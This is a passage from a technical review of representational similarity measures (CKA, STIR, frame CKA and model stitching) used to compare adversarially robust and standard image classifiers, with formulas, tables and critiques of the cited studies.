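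Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They shifted the representations of one class in a direction that did not cross a linear classifier's boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to 0, though the same classifier still labeled both the original and shifted representations with more than 90% accuracy. Shifting the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but only when the shift was much larger.

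They then redesigned whole heat maps by training the network further to keep its original outputs while matching a heat map of their choice, in one case a picture of a Christmas tree. Accuracy was 85.9% before this training, 85.5% after they made all layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them as dissimilar as possible. In the network with maximally similar layers, part of a single class had moved away from all the other images, although no term in the training loss targeted this. They also trained ResNet-34 networks of two, four and five times the basic width to match the heat map of the narrowest one, which removed the block structure and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

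*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports a similar result for an ImageNet classifier. The researchers gradually changed the weights to lower the network's CKA with its original version while holding its outputs steady on 512 photographs. CKA fell below the level of an untrained network, while accuracy fell by less than 1%. Random weight changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so general damage cannot explain the drop in CKA.

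These results mainly cast doubt on the finding of low similarity between robust and standard networks, because a few images can produce a low score. The extreme images behind the block structure of a standard WRN-28-10 could easily lower the score on their own. Strong noise in one network can also lower it, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows for two otherwise identical representations. However, the deep layers of standard networks of different widths resemble one another, which would be unlikely if each network's own extreme images dominated its scores.

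The redesigned heat maps are also relevant to long-range similarity, but they don't show that the pattern is an illusion. Davari and colleagues trained their networks to produce those maps. They acknowledge that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications, and urge caution especially when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled. Cianfarani and colleagues trained both kinds of network themselves, with the same architecture and data, so the change in their heat maps is probably a real effect of adversarial training. Their conclusion that the layers are less specialised is much less certain, because layers can become more or less similar without affecting how well the network classifies images.

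### Similarity that comes from the images

Two early layers can also have a high CKA because neither has changed the images much. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random ResNet-18 networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have had far more in common than the random pair.

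The proposed correction removes the part of each layer's Gram matrix that the pixels can explain. If K is the layer's Gram matrix and K₀ the Gram matrix of the raw images, the corrected matrix is

$$\tilde K=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}$$

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Cui and colleagues then discard any negative eigenvalues, rescale the result and compute CKA as usual. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

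A larger test compared 50 pairs of trained networks with 50 pairs of random ones, block by block. In the third and fourth of the eight blocks, the corrected CKA scores of all 50 trained pairs were significantly above those of the random pairs, while none of the ordinary CKA scores were. Neither version could separate the two groups in later blocks. The correction also barely improved how well the scores predicted behaviour, as their correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

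Davari and colleagues found the same problem in early layers when they compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with an untrained one and with one that had memorised random labels. CKA was fairly high, although the filters looked completely different and linear probes showed that the features were not equally useful.

This weakens the claim that attacks leave early layers almost unaffected. The attack barely changes the pixels, so even an untrained network could give clean and attacked images a high score in its early layers. CKA is also insensitive to small changes in general. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of language models, derives the approximate bound

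$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\;\le\;\frac{2\lVert E\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F}$$

for a small change E in the activations. Halving the change therefore cuts the largest possible drop in CKA to a quarter. If the change is a tenth as large as the activations themselves (‖E‖_F = 0.1‖X‖_F) and the participation ratio is 10, the score cannot fall below about 0.94. Every image may have moved, and the score does not show whether it moved towards another class.

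The pixels could also explain some of the similarity between distant layers. If robust networks preserve more of the images' original arrangement at every depth, those layers will resemble one another because they all resemble the input. The correction could then remove too much, since staying close to the input might be an effect of adversarial training. Researchers should therefore report the score with and without the correction.

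Cui and colleagues expect ordinary CKA to lead to the same conclusions as the corrected version when the networks use the same dataset, as they did in Cianfarani and colleagues' study. This offers some reassurance for comparisons between trained networks. But the score of 0.99 between random networks also came from a single dataset, so a high score in an early layer means little on its own.

### Which measures do well on images

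Researchers can also test many measures at once on networks with known differences. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, ask which measures suit comparisons of neural data in neuroscience and AI, and note that some studies judge a measure by whether it can distinguish models of different origin or construction. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested 24 measures in this way and also against differences in the models' predictions. Their benchmark covers images, language and graphs, and has six tests:

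- **Accuracy:** do networks that differ only in their random seed have less similar representations when their accuracies differ more?
- **Predictions:** does the same hold for differences in their individual predictions?
- **Random labels:** can the measure distinguish networks trained with different shares of random labels?
- **Shortcuts:** can it distinguish networks trained on images with artificial clues that reveal the label more or less reliably?
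- **Augmentation:** can it distinguish networks whose training images were altered to different degrees?
- **Layer order:** are neighbouring layers more similar than distant ones?

The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The middle three tests measure how well a score separates the groups of networks, and the others are rank correlations. A perfect result is 1 on every test. RSA stands for representational similarity analysis.

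| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Predictions | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Random labels | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Layer order | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Jaccard similarity, which compares nearest neighbours, did best overall across the image networks. CKA came eighth for images, first for language and eleventh for graphs. No measure was best throughout, and the overall ranking for images does not reliably hold for a particular network. On this ResNet-18, CKA matched or beat Jaccard in five of the six tests.

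The augmentation result is probably the most relevant to robust networks, since CKA distinguished networks trained with different amounts of image alteration fairly well. However, none of the six tests involves adversarial training, and only the layer-order test covers layers other than the last hidden one. The low figures for accuracy and predictions are also a reason for caution in inferring behaviour from a similarity score. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) similarly found that, after the weights of individual layers were replaced, linear CKA predicted the resulting test accuracy less well than two other measures that compare activations or outputs.

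### How much the original checks answer

Cianfarani and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues' result on the deletion problem but say, without explaining why, that it "does not impact the manner in which we use CKA". They compare heat maps computed in the same way for both kinds of network, but the weakness would affect both equally only if they spread their variance over components in a similar way. If adversarial training strengthens a coarse property such as overall brightness, as the ResNet-20 results weakly suggest, CKA could miss more in a robust network than in a standard one.

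Their repeat with SVCCA and Procrustes showed the same trend and is a better answer, because SVCCA depends less on a few strong directions. But the repeat used ResNet-18, where SVCCA scored only 0.20 and Procrustes 0.55 in the layer-order test, compared with 0.87 for CKA. Agreement from these two weaker measures therefore adds less support than agreement from two good ones would. The repeat also used only ordinary images, so it does not test the claim about attacked images in early layers.

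They also checked how much the scores vary by chance. They trained three copies each of a robust and a standard WRN-28-1 from different random seeds, and the heat maps varied little between copies. This supports the claim of long-range similarity in narrow networks. It is weaker evidence about wide standard networks, where different copies can have blocks dominated by different images. They also repeated the CKA calculation three times on the same trained WRN-28-10. The results varied little, which shows that minibatch CKA is precise, but not that another trained copy would give the same result. Neither check shows how much of the low similarity between robust and standard networks would appear between any two separately trained networks.

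### Controls for a sound comparison

A study needs several measures with different weaknesses. For images, CKA, Procrustes and a nearest-neighbour measure such as Jaccard would be a reasonable set. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich used four measures when they retested robust networks in 2025. Davari and colleagues also recommend using several measures, and plotting the representations where possible. A plot can reveal a few extreme images, and recomputing the scores without them shows how much those images affect the result. The number of images also affects the scores. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version that emphasises close pairs needed 30,000.

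To judge whether the similarity between robust and standard networks is low, researchers should train several networks of each kind from different random seeds and compare that similarity, at each depth, with the similarity between two robust networks and between two standard ones. If robust and standard networks score 0.3 and two standard networks also score 0.3, adversarial training need not be the cause of the low score. Ding and colleagues used this kind of baseline to decide when a deletion was detectable.

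An untrained network with the same architecture shows how similar the layers are before any learning. This comparison is especially important for residual networks and vision transformers, because their shortcut connections can make layers similar even without training. The untrained network should have ordinary initial weights, because the random networks that Cui and colleagues made with strong noise may behave differently.

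The last control applies CKA to the raw pixels. For ordinary images, CKA between the pixels and each layer shows how much of the images' arrangement in pixel space that layer preserves. For attacked images, CKA between the clean and attacked pixels gives a baseline for the layers' scores. If the pixels already score 0.98, an early layer with the same score has not necessarily resisted the attack. If a later layer still scores 0.98 in a robust network but only 0.5 in standard and untrained ones, the robust network has probably learned not to amplify the attack.

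## Comparisons on images built from one network's own features

The controls described so far deal with extreme images, chance differences between networks and similarity already present in the pixels. They do not help when two networks use different features that happen to appear in the same photographs. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that such features make networks look much more alike than they are. The researchers therefore compared networks on artificial images, each built to contain the features that one network uses.

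### Cat ears and cat tails

In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) illustrates the problem using two imaginary neurons, one that responds only to cat ears and one that responds only to cat tails. Most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail, and photographs without cats show neither. The two activations therefore rise and fall together, so CKA is high even though the neurons respond to different parts of the picture.

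Switching to another similarity measure does not solve this. If every cat photograph shows ears and a tail, the ear neuron and the tail neuron output the same number for every image, so Procrustes, SVCCA and Jaccard similarity would find no difference either. To tell the neurons apart, a researcher has to change the images so that ears and tails no longer appear together.

The same problem could hide differences between robust and standard networks. According to the 2019 account of robust and non-robust features, an ordinary photograph of a horse contains both. A network that relies on the horse's outline and one that relies on an imperceptible texture could therefore arrange ordinary photographs in much the same way.

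### How image inversion works

An *inverted image* is an image optimised until one chosen network represents it almost exactly as it represents a target image, like the adjusted images of Engstrom and colleagues. Jones and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. Choose a target image t, such as a cat, and a seed image s from a different class, such as a toucan.
2. Run the target through the network and record its representation r(t) in the layer just before the output.
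3. Starting from the seed, compute how far the current image x is from the target's representation, using the loss below.
4. Keep the network's weights fixed, change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

$$\mathcal L(x)=\frac{\lVert r(x)-r(t)\rVert_2}{\lVert r(t)\rVert_2}$$

This search works like PGD, except that it changes the image to match a representation instead of to raise the loss on a label, and it has no effective perturbation budget. Jones's published code takes 2,000 steps and allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1,000. Turning a black 224-by-224 colour image white is a change of only 388, so the limit never applies.

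If the network recognises cats only by their tails, adding a tail to the toucan lowers the loss, and adding ears has no effect. The search therefore ends with a toucan that has a cat's tail. The tail neuron responds to this image as it did to the cat, while the ear neuron does not respond. The method depends on the search being local. Many images have the same representation as the cat, including the cat photograph, but a search that starts at the toucan makes only the changes needed to match that representation.

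The effect on CKA is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that each neuron outputs 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, that the dataset has C equally common classes, and that each target gets a random seed from another class. The tail comes from the target and the ears from the seed, so the two outputs have a correlation of −1/(C−1), and

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{(C-1)^2}$$

With ten classes, CKA falls from 1 on photographs to about 0.01 on inverted images. The method would fail with only two classes, cat and non-cat, because each image would get a seed from the other class. The two neurons' outputs would then be exact opposites, and CKA would be 1 again because it ignores the sign of a correlation.

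### Two scores from the same idea

Let X be a set of ordinary images and X′ their inverted versions, built through network m₁. Jones and colleagues give the inverted images to both networks and compare the results:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\big(m_1(X'),\,m_2(X')\big)$$

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a closely related score at about the same time. STIR, short for Similarity Through Inverted Representations, compares the second network with itself:

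$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2\mid m_1)=\frac1k\sum_{X'}\mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\,m_2(X')\big)$$

The sum runs over k sets of inverted images. By construction, m₁ represents X and X′ almost identically. STIR measures whether m₂ also ignores the differences between them. Nanda and colleagues also start from random pixels instead of a photograph of another class.

STIR and Jones and colleagues' score can give different results, although Jones's walkthrough treats them as the same metric. In the earlier example, layer X holds an animal-or-truck feature and a background feature at equal strength, while layer Y holds only the animal-or-truck feature. An image inverted through X has the same class and background as the original, so Y responds exactly as it did to the original, and STIR(Y | X) is 1. An image inverted through Y has the same class, but its background comes from the seed. If that background is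 unrelated to the original one, STIR(X | Y) is 0.50. Jones and colleagues' score is 0.71 in both cases.

STIR therefore has a direction, unlike ordinary CKA. It can also be high when the two networks arrange images differently, because it never compares their representations with each other. Jones and colleagues' score is high only if the two networks arrange the inverted images alike. Neither score measures whether one network could use the other's features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) addresses this limitation by combining inverted images with stitching.

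### STIR for robust and standard networks

Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, some normally and some adversarially against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1. They compared the last hidden layers on 1,000 training images and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives results for both directions when the two networks had the same kind of training.

| Networks compared | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Same prediction on inverted images | Worst-case STIR |
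|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard networks | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Two robust networks | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| Robust network, images inverted through a standard one | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14% | 0.054 |
| Standard network, images inverted through a robust one | 0.536 | 0.509 | 56% | 0.070 |

Two standard networks are slightly more similar than two robust ones by CKA, but much less similar by STIR. Both standard networks separate the same ten classes, which is enough for a high CKA in this layer, but they evidently use partly different features to do so. They made the same prediction on only 35% to 52% of images inverted through one of them, compared with about 90% for robust networks.

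The CKA column also gives the similarity between two separately trained networks of the same kind, a baseline that the layer-by-layer studies lacked. Pairs of the same kind score 0.94 or more, while the mixed pair scores 0.54. At least in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, adversarial training changes the representation far more than new random starting weights do.

A standard network keeps more of its original representation on images inverted through a robust network than a robust network does on images inverted through a standard one. Nanda and colleagues suggest that standard networks ignore some changes that they should not, and that robust networks mostly lack this fault. The same pattern appeared when they compared two adversarially trained networks, one trained with ten-step attacks (51.5% robust accuracy) and the other with single-step attacks (34.6%). The less robust network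 had a STIR of 0.93 on images inverted through the more robust one, and the score in the other direction was 0.86.

For the worst-case scores, the group changed the search so that it looks for images on which the networks disagree:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(x')=\lVert m_1(x')-m_1(x)\rVert_2-\lVert m_2(x')-m_2(x)\rVert_2$$

Minimising this loss keeps the first network's representation close to the original while pushing the second network's away. The score then drops to 0.10 or less for every pair, including two robust networks with the same architecture and training. The usual STIR of 0.93 therefore describes the images that an ordinary search tends to find, not every image that the first network represents in nearly the same way as the original. Adversarial training does not rule out such disagreements, because it covers only small changes to training images, while these searches start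 from random pixels without a limit on how far they can change them.

### Depth, data and training method

Nanda and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights. In standard pairs, STIR was high in the first layers and fell with depth, while in robust pairs it stayed high throughout. This held for both ResNet-18 and VGG16, an older design without shortcut connections. Adversarial training also raised STIR at every depth when one network had learned CIFAR-10 and the other CIFAR-100. Cianfarani and colleagues had found large differences between the last stages of robust networks of different widths, but the two results are compatible because networks can have a high STIR even if they arrange images differently.

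The training method mattered more than the group expected. They trained ResNet-18 networks with standard adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART. All three methods gave similar clean and robust accuracy, but STIR between networks trained by different methods was generally only about 0.5, except possibly between standard adversarial training and TRADES. Two networks with the same adversarial training had scored above 0.9. Networks can therefore be similarly robust while being invariant to different changes in their inputs.

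### The modified universality hypothesis

Jones and colleagues compared architectures on ImageNet. CKA between nine standard architectures averaged 0.67 on ordinary validation photographs but was far lower on inverted images. By this measure, much of the apparent similarity between standard architectures comes from features that occur together in photographs.

Jones and colleagues then repeated the comparison with robust networks. As an architecture became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture rose, whether or not the other network was robust. The overlap between robust and standard networks was again asymmetric. They concluded that the representations of robust networks are closely entangled with those of standard networks of many architectures.

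The *universality hypothesis* holds that networks trained on the same task learn the same features, whatever their architecture or starting weights. The low scores of standard networks on inverted images are evidence against it. Jones and colleagues proposed a *modified universality hypothesis*, which holds that different architectures converge on similar features under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness. If this is right, researchers could study one robust network and apply what they learn to all other robust networks. *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) had already suggested that the features of a *slightly* robust network might give insight into every standard network trained on the same kind of data.

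The STIR results for TRADES and MART count against the strongest version of the hypothesis. The networks had the same architecture, dataset and level of robustness, but their invariances still differed considerably. A network's features apparently depend on the method used to make it robust as well as on its level of robustness.

### Small changes to a single image

Inverting thousands of images is slow. Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames on Data Manifolds*, found a similar trend with a cheaper method that needs no inverted images. They take one photograph x and make 19 slightly altered versions of it, for example a little brighter or rotated by two degrees. Each alteration defines a direction v in pixel space. The group then estimates how a layer F responds to a very small step h in that direction:

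$$\frac{F(x+hv)-F(x)}{h}$$

The 19 responses form a matrix with one row per direction. The *frame CKA* at that image is the CKA between two networks' matrices. It compares how the networks respond to small changes in one image rather than how they arrange many images.

Kvinge and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 3 and 5. The network trained with a budget of 5 was more similar to the one trained with 3 than to the one trained with 0.1. They describe this as the trend that Jones and colleagues had found, but their evidence is weaker. All of the networks had the same architecture, so the result does not concern similarity between architectures. A budget of 3 is also much closer to 5 than 0.1 is, so those two networks may be more similar because they were trained with similar budgets. Comparing two networks trained with a budget of 0.1, and separately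 two trained with 5, would distinguish this explanation from a general effect of robustness.

Under Frame CKA, adversarial training made the layers of a ResNet-50 less similar to one another, whereas ordinary CKA had shown similarity spreading across the layers of robust Wide ResNets. Differences in architecture and data may contribute, but both findings could also hold in the same network, because successive layers can keep the overall arrangement of images while changing how they respond to a small rotation or a change in brightness.

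### The 2025 retest

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested the modified universality hypothesis more broadly in 2025. Jones and colleagues had compared representations rather than predictions, relied mainly on CKA, and used only ImageNet. Klabunde and colleagues used four measures (CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard similarity and representation topology divergence) and three datasets: ImageNet1k (the usual 1,000-class ImageNet), ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset) and CIFAR-10.

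They compared up to seven convolutional architectures, including ResNet-18 and VGG-16, at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3. On CIFAR-10 the largest budget was 1 because the images are smaller. For each pair of networks trained on the same data with the same budget, they compared the last hidden layers on ordinary images and on images inverted through each of the two networks.

| Test | ImageNet1k | ImageNet100 | CIFAR-10 |
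|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity on ordinary images | Rises with robustness on all four measures | No consistent trend | No consistent trend |
| Similarity on inverted images | Rises with robustness | Rises with robustness | Rises with robustness |

The trends on ImageNet1k were similar across measures, so the original finding does not depend on CKA. The dataset mattered more. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness on ordinary images. Absolute similarity was high on ImageNet100 but not on CIFAR-10.

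The missing trends are only weak evidence that robustness has no effect on those datasets. ImageNet100 had four architectures, or six pairs at each budget, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate trend. On CIFAR-10, some networks were poorly trained. The two standard Wide ResNets reached about 83% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% for the standard WRN-28-10 of Cianfarani and colleagues. The ResNet-18's clean accuracy also rises from 81.9% at a budget of 0.25 to 90.3% at 0.5, although a larger budget usually lowers it. The networks for different budgets may have been mixed up, either in the table or in the analysis. A repeat with better-trained networks and more architectures would show whether the dataset matters.

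### Similar representations, different predictions

Klabunde and colleagues found that the share of ordinary images that two networks classified alike fell as robustness rose. If robust networks converged on one solution, they should also make the same predictions, so this share should have risen.

Lower accuracy explains part of this, because two networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. The possible range of agreement between two networks follows from their accuracies. It is largest when the more accurate network is right wherever the other is, and both otherwise make the same mistakes. It is smallest when their correct answers overlap as little as possible. For a ResNet-18 and the widest network in the study, the clean accuracies on ImageNet1k give these limits:

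| Budget | ResNet-18 accuracy | Wide ResNet-50-4 accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.8% | 77.9% | 47.7% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 69.7% | 22.8% | 83.4% |

The observed agreement was well below the upper limit, but its position within the possible range did rise with robustness. Klabunde and colleagues give this increase little weight because the lower limit assumes an unlikely pattern of errors. Still, the fall in observed agreement counts more clearly against the claim that robust networks behave identically than against the weaker claim that adversarial training makes them more alike. On inverted images, agreement rose with robustness on both ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10.

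To find the source of the disagreement in the most robust ImageNet1k networks, the group tested whether two networks represent most images alike but differ on the ones they classify differently. They did not find this pattern. CKA, Procrustes and topology divergence gave slightly *higher* similarity for the images classified differently. Jaccard similarity was lower, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

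That left the final layer, which turns the last representation into class scores. Klabunde and colleagues replaced it in each robust network with a new linear classifier and trained only that classifier on ordinary ImageNet1k images for 30 epochs. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals and lost some robustness, but they agreed with one another more than the original classifiers did in either the robust or the standard networks, except in pairs that included the ResNet-18. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that the representations converge but the classifiers do not, possibly because the classifiers have too little time to adapt after the layers below them stop changing much.

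Another explanation is that the new classifiers agree because they had the same simple training on unattacked images, while the original ones were trained to withstand attacks. The comparison with standard networks is also uneven because it compares retrained classifiers with original ones. Retraining the standard networks' final layers in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from the robust representations and how much from retraining. In either case, a high similarity score for the last hidden layer does not guarantee similar predictions.

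### Do inverted images favour robust networks?

The rise in similarity on inverted images, the most consistent result in the retest, has a possible flaw. Inverted images made with standard networks tend to look like their seeds, as Engstrom and colleagues had seen. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) asked people whether an inverted image looked more like its target or its seed. For ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, people chose the target 99.5% of the time when the network was robust and 5.3% when it was standard.

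An image that looks like a toucan but that a standard network represents as a cat is close to an adversarial example. Adversarial training teaches a network not to respond to the changes that produce such images, so a robust network will usually represent the image as a toucan, and the similarity score between the two networks will be low. Images inverted through a robust network visibly contain parts of the target, so other robust networks can respond to them. Similarity on inverted images might therefore rise with robustness simply because adversarial training works, without the networks converging on a common set of features.

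The STIR results show that this explanation is incomplete. Robust networks do not score higher on every kind of inverted image. On images made with a standard network, another standard network scored about 0.6 and a robust one scored 0.41. On images made with a robust network, another robust network scored 0.93 and a standard one scored 0.51. Part of that second gap may come from traces of the random starting pixels, which a standard network could amplify. But such traces cannot explain the low scores between robust networks trained with MART and those trained with standard adversarial training. Those scores also show that robustness alone does not produce high scores.

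Robustness does not fully determine what inverted images look like. For a robust VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, people matched the inverted image to its target only 38.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for a robust ResNet-18. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, built similar images from random noise and tested whether people could recognise them. A network's vulnerability to attack did not fully predict how recognisable its images were. People struggled most with the images that other networks also failed to recognise. This supports Jones and colleagues' view that a standard network ignores some changes that other networks do not.

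The differences between datasets are harder to reconcile with convergence. On ImageNet1k, similarity also rises on ordinary photographs, where the objection does not apply. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, the trend is consistent only on inverted images, as one would expect if the method itself favoured robust networks.

The number of inversion steps may add to this. Klabunde and colleagues used three steps, while Jones and colleagues used 2,000. If the search made no progress, the inverted images would be the seed photographs, and the score would equal ordinary similarity. Robust networks need larger changes to the image, so three steps may leave more of the seed photograph intact for them than for standard networks. The score could then rise with robustness because the inversion becomes less complete. The published examples suggest that this is at most part of the explanation, since the images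 made with robust networks clearly contain elements of the target. Repeating the test on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 steps would show whether the small number of steps contributes to the result.

The search method also affects the result. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes the inverted image to look different from the target. Even for robust networks, the resulting images then looked nothing like their targets. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared inverted images with images from a gradient-free search that pushes a layer's representation as far from the original as it can. The inverted images stayed much closer to the original photographs, for both robust and standard networks. Ordinary inversion therefore finds only some of the changes that a network is insensitive to, and two networks could match on these but differ on the rest.

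*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) provides evidence for convergence that does not rely on inversion. It examined networks that predict activity in the human visual system and identified the image changes that most strongly affected each network's predictions. These changes were almost unrelated from one standard network to another, even when the networks predicted brain activity equally well. Robust training partly aligned them. This points in the same direction as Jones and colleagues' finding, though partial alignment is much less than a universal set of features.

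A better test of the hypothesis would separate features that usually occur together, but without using a network. Researchers could edit photographs so that cats' tails appear on toucans and cats' ears on dogs, then give the same pictures to every pair of networks. The images would no longer depend on how robust a network is, so if similarity rose with robustness, that would be much stronger evidence that robust networks use the same features.

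## Joining the layers of robust and standard networks

The scores described so far compare how two networks respond to the same images. Stitching instead directly tests whether one network can perform its task using the other's features. A researcher joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer, then measures how well the combined network performs.

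### How stitching works

Call the network that supplies the first layers the front network f, and the one that supplies the rest the end network g. If f≤i stands for the first i layers of f, and g>i for the layers of g after the i-th, the joined network is

$$h_\theta = g_{>i}\circ T_\theta\circ f_{\le i}$$

The researcher freezes f and g and trains only the weights θ of the joining layer T. This layer has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. For convolutional networks, the usual choice is a 1×1 convolution with a bias. It applies the same affine map to the channel values at every position in the image, so it can rescale, mix or drop channels but cannot combine values from neighbouring positions. In a ResNet-18, it has between 4,160 weights (at 64 channels) and 262,656 (at 512), compared with about 11 million in the whole network.

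Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and two groups independently developed it further in 2021. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights, usually with little loss of accuracy. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, did the same with pairs in which one network was trained with labels and the other without. To check that the joining layer alone did not explain the accuracy, they also tried an untrained front network. The joined network then made many more errors, especially when they joined it at a deep layer.

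Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, applied stitching to robust networks. For clean accuracy, they trained the joining layer to minimise the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[L(h_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

For robust accuracy, they trained it adversarially:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,L(h_\theta(x),y)+\alpha\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(h_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

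The weight α sets the balance between clean and attacked images. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary objective, and setting α = 1 uses only attacked images. The attack targets the whole joined network, but training still changes only the joining layer.

### Joining for clean accuracy

Balogh and Jelasity used four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two were robust networks from RobustBench, with clean accuracies of 84.6% and 80.2% and robust accuracies of 56.7% and 52.1%. The other two were standard networks, with clean accuracies of 90.7% and 93.7% and no robustness. The researchers joined pairs of networks after each of the eight residual blocks, always at the same depth in both, and ran each experiment three times. They measured robustness at ε = 8/255 with a faster version of AutoAttack, which gave robust accuracies about one point higher than the full version did for the two robust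 networks.

A joining layer trained on ordinary images could connect robust and standard networks at every depth, with clean accuracy between those of the two original networks, whichever came first. Robust accuracy was harder to preserve. When the standard network came first, robust accuracy vanished if the join was after the first few blocks. When the robust network came first, it remained only if the join was near the output. Even two robust networks lost their robustness when joined in the first half.

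Joining a robust network to itself, called self-stitching, gave much the same result, so that last result does not necessarily mean that the two robust networks have incompatible features. In self-stitching, the joining layer could have preserved the network's behavior by copying its input unchanged. Instead, clean accuracy rose above that of the original network at almost every depth, while robustness fell, because the joining layer was trained only for clean accuracy. In the early blocks, a few thousand weights were enough to cause this change.

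### Joining for robust accuracy

Adversarial training of the joining layer removes most of this problem. Two robust networks then kept both their clean and their robust accuracy at every depth, and the results for α = 1 and α = 0.5 were almost identical. Combinations that included a standard network depended heavily on where the join was:

| Front network | End network | Robust accuracy, joined near the input | Robust accuracy, joined near the output |
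|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Kept | Kept |
| Robust | Standard | Lost | Kept |
| Standard | Robust | Partly kept | Lost |
| Standard | Standard | Lost | Lost |

At α = 1, some of the failed combinations appeared to have a little robustness, but this came from *degenerate* solutions, in which the joined network assigned most images to a single class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that always predicts "horse" is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change its prediction. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on any image, while one that an attack makes confidently wrong has a much higher loss. If only attacked images count and the joining layer cannot resist the attack, training can therefore favor a network that ignores the image.

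At α = 0.5, the training loss also includes clean images, so a joined network is penalized more for ignoring the image. With this setting, a standard pair joined near the output recovered its clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy stayed close to zero. A robust front joined early to a standard end recovered only part of its clean accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity therefore prefer α = 0.5. They also track how often each joined network predicts its most common class, because a network that predicts the same class for every image could reach 10% robust accuracy and be mistaken for partly compatible.

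They repeated the experiments, mostly with single runs, on ResNet-50, PreActResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 networks and on three simpler datasets, and found similar patterns. However, the networks were not completely frozen. Their batch-normalisation statistics could adapt while the joining layer trained, which could affect the results. Freezing the statistics made almost no difference in preliminary tests, but these covered only joining for clean accuracy. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so the adversarial experiments need the same check.

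### Why the last layers are easy to replace

Balogh and Jelasity attribute the success near the output to the way images of the same class cluster together towards the end of any classifier, robust or standard. Their two-dimensional plots of both kinds of network show these clusters becoming clearer from the fourth block to the eighth.

Tight clusters make joining easy. Suppose that the front network places each of ten classes in a tight cluster, and that no cluster's centre is a weighted average of the other nine (with weights that add up to 1, negative ones allowed). A layer with 512 channels has ample room for ten such centres. An affine map can then send the centres to any ten points, including those where the end network's own earlier layers would place the ten classes, regardless of which visual features formed the clusters. This argument ignores differences between positions in the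 image.

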